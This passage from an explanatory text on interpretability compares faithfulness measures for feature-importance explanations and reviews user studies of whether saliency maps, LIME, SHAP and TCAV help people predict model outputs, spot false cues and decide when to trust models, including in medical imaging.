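The advice to define the question first also applies to measures of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues (November 2026) show that three common measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In the formulas below, s is the model's score for the label it gave, x is the input, φ is the list of importance values, and R is the set of features an explanation selects, such as the top two.

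*Infidelity* tests whether the values predict the effect of changing the input by an amount I:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The product φ · I multiplies each value by the change in its feature and adds up the results. Lower infidelity is better.

*Sufficiency* tests whether the selected features are enough to keep the score high:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

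Lower is again better. *Comprehensiveness* tests whether the score depends on the selected features, so higher is better:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, all present, and a score of 20. Removing one feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. If only two features are present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. They compare three explanations, using single removals for infidelity and the top two features for the other measures:

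| Importance values | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first is perfect on infidelity because its values are exactly the effects of removing each feature alone. It does worst on the other two because features 1 and 2 raise the score very little by themselves, and removing both still leaves a score of 6. The model is also ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

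Infidelity can also rank the same two methods differently depending on how the tester changes the input. The small model's occlusion values are 6 and 4, and its Shapley values are 4 and 2. If the tester removes one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and Shapley values have 4. If the tester removes both features together, the output falls by 6. Shapley values predict a fall of 6 and have an infidelity of 0, while occlusion predicts a fall of 10 and has an infidelity of 16.

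#### Justifying a choice

Shanklin and colleagues think "accurate" is an incomplete requirement until somebody says what the explanation is supposed to tell the reader, so they don't consider one of these measures right and the others faulty. A list of two features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and one of these claims can be true while the other is false.

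They describe eight measures in a common three-part form: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Anyone who evaluates an explanation should justify these choices. They suggest basing the justification on what the explanation has to explain, the rules that apply to it and its purpose, as they do for loan notices.

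Under this approach, a developer who wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark has reason to use comprehensiveness. An editor who wants a short extract that supports the same label as the full article has reason to use sufficiency. Someone who wants to predict the effects of particular changes from the values should measure infidelity with those changes.

The approach narrows the choice of measure but doesn't always settle it, as the joint effects in loan notices showed. The common form also leaves out ROAR, because ROAR retrains the model instead of comparing the outputs of a fixed one. A developer could also try several measures and then justify the one with the most flattering scores. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to report the measure and justify it, so others can examine the reasoning, but an auditor would also want to know whether the developer chose the measure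 before seeing the scores.

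## Do people judge models better with these explanations?

An explanation can score well on faithfulness and still be useless to the person reading it. To test usefulness, researchers give people a task and compare those who see the importance values with those who don't. Many studies only ask people for their opinions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether each map contained enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings measure satisfaction, but people can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the model.

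Readers also use explanations for different tasks, such as predicting the model's output, noticing its errors, deciding when to follow its advice, or finding out whether it relies on a *false cue*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

### Predicting the output

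In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested how well 64 people with a technical background could predict a network's output. For each of 14 photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would report a particular animal, which was a cat for half of the photographs and a horse for the other half. Half of the participants also saw an LRP map beside each example. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about, which could have given away the answer.

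Participants with saliency maps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those without. The difference is about half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium effect, but it amounts to less than one extra photograph out of 14 and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The network had reported the animal in nine of every 12 examples and did so in 10 of the 14 test photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 percent, better than either group.

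The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network responded to. With maps, 83.9 percent of the features people named were things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6 percent without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. But someone who knows that legs matter still doesn't know from that how much they matter, or whether the network will detect them in the next photograph.

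*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) used a different prediction task. A network decided whether a photograph contained a train or a bus, and participants predicted whether blurring part of the photograph would change its decision. The study divided its 42 participants, who all had some experience with machine learning, into seven groups of only five to seven people. The group without saliency maps was right 56.9 percent of the time. The six groups with maps scored between 54.2 and 68.1 percent, and none of the differences was significant.

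The participants' descriptions of the network are more revealing. When the network had found no train or bus, blurring didn't change its decision. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only 3 of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. Some of the others proposed elaborate theories about camera angles or streaks of colour. The maps may have distracted people from a simple pattern, although six people without maps are too few to be sure.

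Im and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment by Chen and colleagues (2022), in which LIME significantly improved people's performance. One task was to predict how a model would respond to a changed input, but the model had only two variables. Two importance values can convey much of what such a model does, but a saliency map of a photograph can't do the same for an image model.

### Noticing errors

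Alqaraawi and colleagues chose many photographs that the network got wrong. Across both groups, people predicted its output correctly for 79.4 percent of the animals it recognised, but for only 36.7 percent of those it missed and 46.9 percent of those it reported by mistake. People expected the network to be right 67.3 percent of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs.

The maps may have helped a little here. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures, 43.8 percent for missed animals and 49.2 percent for false reports, apparently for the group with maps. If so, the group without maps was right about only 30 percent of the missed animals, and most of the overall benefit came from these photographs. Even with maps, people did worse than chance on the network's errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they designed the experiment to measure overall accuracy, not to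 compare types of error.

Im and colleagues also tested whether maps help people choose between two models. One had learned to detect trains and buses from correct labels. The other had learned from photographs of cars, vans and trucks with the wrong label, so it mostly detected cars. Participants saw 32 practice examples, then judged which model was more likely to be right about new photographs and which would suit a company's needs. People without maps were right 67.8 percent of the time. The others saw maps either in practice only or in the test as well:

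| Kind of map | Practice only | Practice and test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| "Oracle" | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these results differed significantly from 67.8 percent after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The closest to significance was SmoothGrad's 48.9 percent, which would mean that the maps did harm. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The uncertainty is also larger than the paper reports, because its calculations appear to treat all answers as independent, although each person gave 15.

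The oracle result is more informative because Im and colleagues used hand-written rules to draw the oracle maps, so that the difference between the two models' maps always indicated the right answer. Participants still interpreted them in many different ways. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps described one model's tendency to mistake cars for trains or buses, compared with one of the six without maps, but this didn't lead to significantly better choices. A more faithful method would therefore not be enough, since people also need to know how to read the map.

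### Finding a false cue

The best-known successes of saliency maps are in revealing false cues that models rely on. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used heat maps to examine a classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. The maps highlighted a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a picture of a car as a horse when they added the tag. The metal hospital markers in the pneumonia X-rays are similar, because they also occupy one visible spot that a map can highlight.

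Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether other people could find such a cue. They trained a classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without LIME explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The effect is large, but the students judged the same predictions twice, and the second look alone may have helped some of them. Alqaraawi and colleagues also question whether the result, which comes from a classifier with two labels and one obvious bias, would hold for more complex networks.

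*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the concept-scoring method TCAV, reports a much worse result. The researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed on it. For one network the caption always named the object, and for another it was random. They measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing it on photographs without captions. They then showed maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to 50 online workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

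The workers identified the more important of the two places 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The two methods' maps never both conveyed the right answer. The experiment had no group without maps, and the researchers didn't test whether people would do better with TCAV scores. Still, the workers only had to say which of two places mattered more, which a saliency map should be good at showing.

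#### Cues that nobody suspects

A developer often doesn't know which false cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with networks they had trained to depend on a false cue. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so a network meant to estimate bone age used the tag instead. Other networks relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

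The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the X-ray, but they often highlighted it for a sound network too. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For the bone-age networks, the average score ranged across methods from 0.65 to 0.81 for the flawed network and from 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. The maps also can't highlight a tag if the developer inspects only X-rays without one.

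In the second part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible false cues, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
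|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the flawed model. With a warning, only the TCAV group did. Clear rejection is a strict standard, though. Even without a warning, people with SmoothGrad maps rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, while the control group rated both the same. The maps seem to have caused some doubt, but their neutral rating of the flawed model might not stop anyone from using it.

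*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown false cues, and argues that some kinds of explanation may be effective.

### Deciding when to trust a model

A useful explanation should make people follow a model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. If the explanation only raises their trust in the model, they will also follow more of the model's mistakes.

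Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each worked with a model that predicted income from census data. Five had SHAP importance charts, and the other six had importance charts from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate function for each feature. The researchers had prepared six common problems. In one, they had replaced missing ages for some high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age.

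On average, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the software because it was popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants, but rated the explanations as no less reasonable and were no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants considered it ready to deploy. All groups saw charts, so the survey can't show whether the charts caused this confidence.

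#### Clinicians

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 94 radiographers and radiography students on X-rays of arms and hands. Each person judged three examinations, first without help, then with a heat map, and then with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

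The feedback improved students' accuracy, except when the AI was wrong or the X-ray showed an abnormality. Yet a heat map ought to be especially useful when the AI is wrong, because the reader could notice that the highlighted area has nothing to do with the injury. Students' trust in the AI fell during the study, which is reasonable because it was wrong so often. The study had no separate group without feedback, so some of the improvement could come from looking at the images again.

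To measure what a saliency map adds, researchers have to compare the AI's prediction with and without it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a May 2026 review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, covers an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. The doctors scored 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also had a map, so almost all of the help came from the prediction.

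Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They found that importance maps often improve clinicians' opinions of an AI system, but that their effect on decisions is less clear. Several studies of explanations based on examples or concepts found improvements in both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call the evidence as a whole methodologically fragile, and they rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

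Explanations also don't reliably prevent people from relying too much on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies on medical AI in general, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases, and clinicians sometimes accepted incorrect recommendations. In two studies, people relied on the AI just as much after researchers added explanations or fitted the system into the clinical workflow.

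### Readers see where, but not what or why

The false cues that people found with maps were mostly visible things in a particular place, such as a tag or snow. Many other causes of a prediction have no location. A network may respond to low contrast or poor lighting, and Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map can't assign these to particular pixels. A map also can't highlight missing evidence. When their network failed to detect an animal, the map usually highlighted very little, because there was little evidence to show. A person might explain the failure by saying that the cat's head is hidden, but a nearly blank map doesn't convey that.

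Professionals may need to know more than which parts of an image influenced a network's output. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated saliency maps as the least satisfactory of the techniques they saw. One objected that the map showed where the AI was looking but not whether it was confident. Another noted that the maps concentrated on the most obvious anatomical boundaries and less on the neighbouring areas, where a mistake is most dangerous. These comments are opinions rather than measurements of performance, but they identify information that surgeons need and saliency maps don't contain.

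### Plausible explanations invite agreement

When a map highlights what readers would have looked at themselves, they can easily conclude that the model reasons as they do. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify deceptive reviews with the help of a model. Highlighted words increased people's trust in the model's predictions even when the researchers had chosen the words at random. Highlighting without the predicted label improved people's accuracy slightly, but showing them the label improved it much more.

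In Kaur and colleagues' survey, some people made up stories to fit the charts, and people who can do that for almost any ranking will rarely notice a wrong one. One participant with a rearranged chart thought the top-ranked features made sense as signs of a high income. Another, with a genuine chart, said that widowed people earn more because they are likely to inherit assets.

People had less confidence in models with rearranged charts, which shows that they react when an explanation conflicts strongly with what they expect. But this reaction only protects them from implausible errors. It can also make them doubt a faithful explanation of a strange model, because that looks wrong too. People also misread highlighted text, because longer words seem more important to them.

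### Maps often don't state the alternative

"Why did the network choose husky?" could mean "why husky and not shih-tzu?" or "why a dog and not a cat?". The shape of the ears may answer the first question, while a long snout would be a better answer to the second. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort maps by two choices that their makers usually leave unstated:

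- A *pointwise* map shows the evidence for one answer. A *contrastive* map shows the evidence for one answer over another.
- The answer can be a single label, such as "husky", or a group of labels, such as all dog breeds.

Suppose the baseline gives both breeds a score of zero, and an explanation divides a photograph's scores among three regions:

| Region | Value for "husky" | Value for "shih-tzu" | Difference |
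|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes and nose | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ears | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Collar | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Score | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The pointwise map for "husky" is brightest on the eyes and nose. This would mislead a reader who wants to know why the network didn't choose "shih-tzu", because that region supports both breeds equally. The contrastive map is brightest on the ears and shows that the collar counted slightly against "husky".

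Software can make a contrastive map by explaining the difference between two scores instead of one score, as researchers do with the logits of two words in a language model. For a group of labels, it can explain the sum of their scores. Elisha and colleagues adapted ten existing methods in this way where necessary and introduced four measures of faithfulness, one for each of four kinds of question. For "why a sports car and not a convertible?", the test blacks out the highest-ranked parts of the photograph in steps and records how the gap between the two probabilities changes. The methods generally did better on questions about groups than on questions about similar labels.

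The framework explains how two people can read the colours of the same map correctly and still draw different conclusions. Its tests measured networks' outputs and involved no participants, so nobody yet knows whether contrastive maps would help people predict outputs or notice errors. Printing the question a map answers above it would remove some of the ambiguity, even for an ordinary pointwise map.

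### Which tasks suit importance values

Saliency maps are most useful when a developer suspects that a model relies on a visible cue in a particular place. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing inputs that contain the suspected cue and computing the map for the label that the cue accompanies. For the bone-age network, that means using an X-ray with the hospital tag and computing the map for the label "before puberty". Because the map can highlight the tag even if the network doesn't rely on it, the developer should then erase the tag and check whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs.

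Developers can also reasonably use maps to form initial suspicions about a model, as long as they keep looking when a map seems clean. They need a varied set of inputs, since an unknown cue may appear in only a few of them, and they need other tests for causes such as blur or lighting.

There is much weaker evidence that these explanations help people predict a model's outputs on new inputs, where the gains were small or absent. People who need to make such predictions may learn more from well-chosen examples of the model's past successes and failures. Examples can also be as useful as maps on other tasks. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) in which importance maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

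Importance values are least suitable for deciding when to trust a single prediction. If a saliency map highlights the right part of an X-ray, a doctor knows that the location is plausible, but the network may still be wrong about what is there. Knowing how often the network is right about similar patients would help the doctor more.
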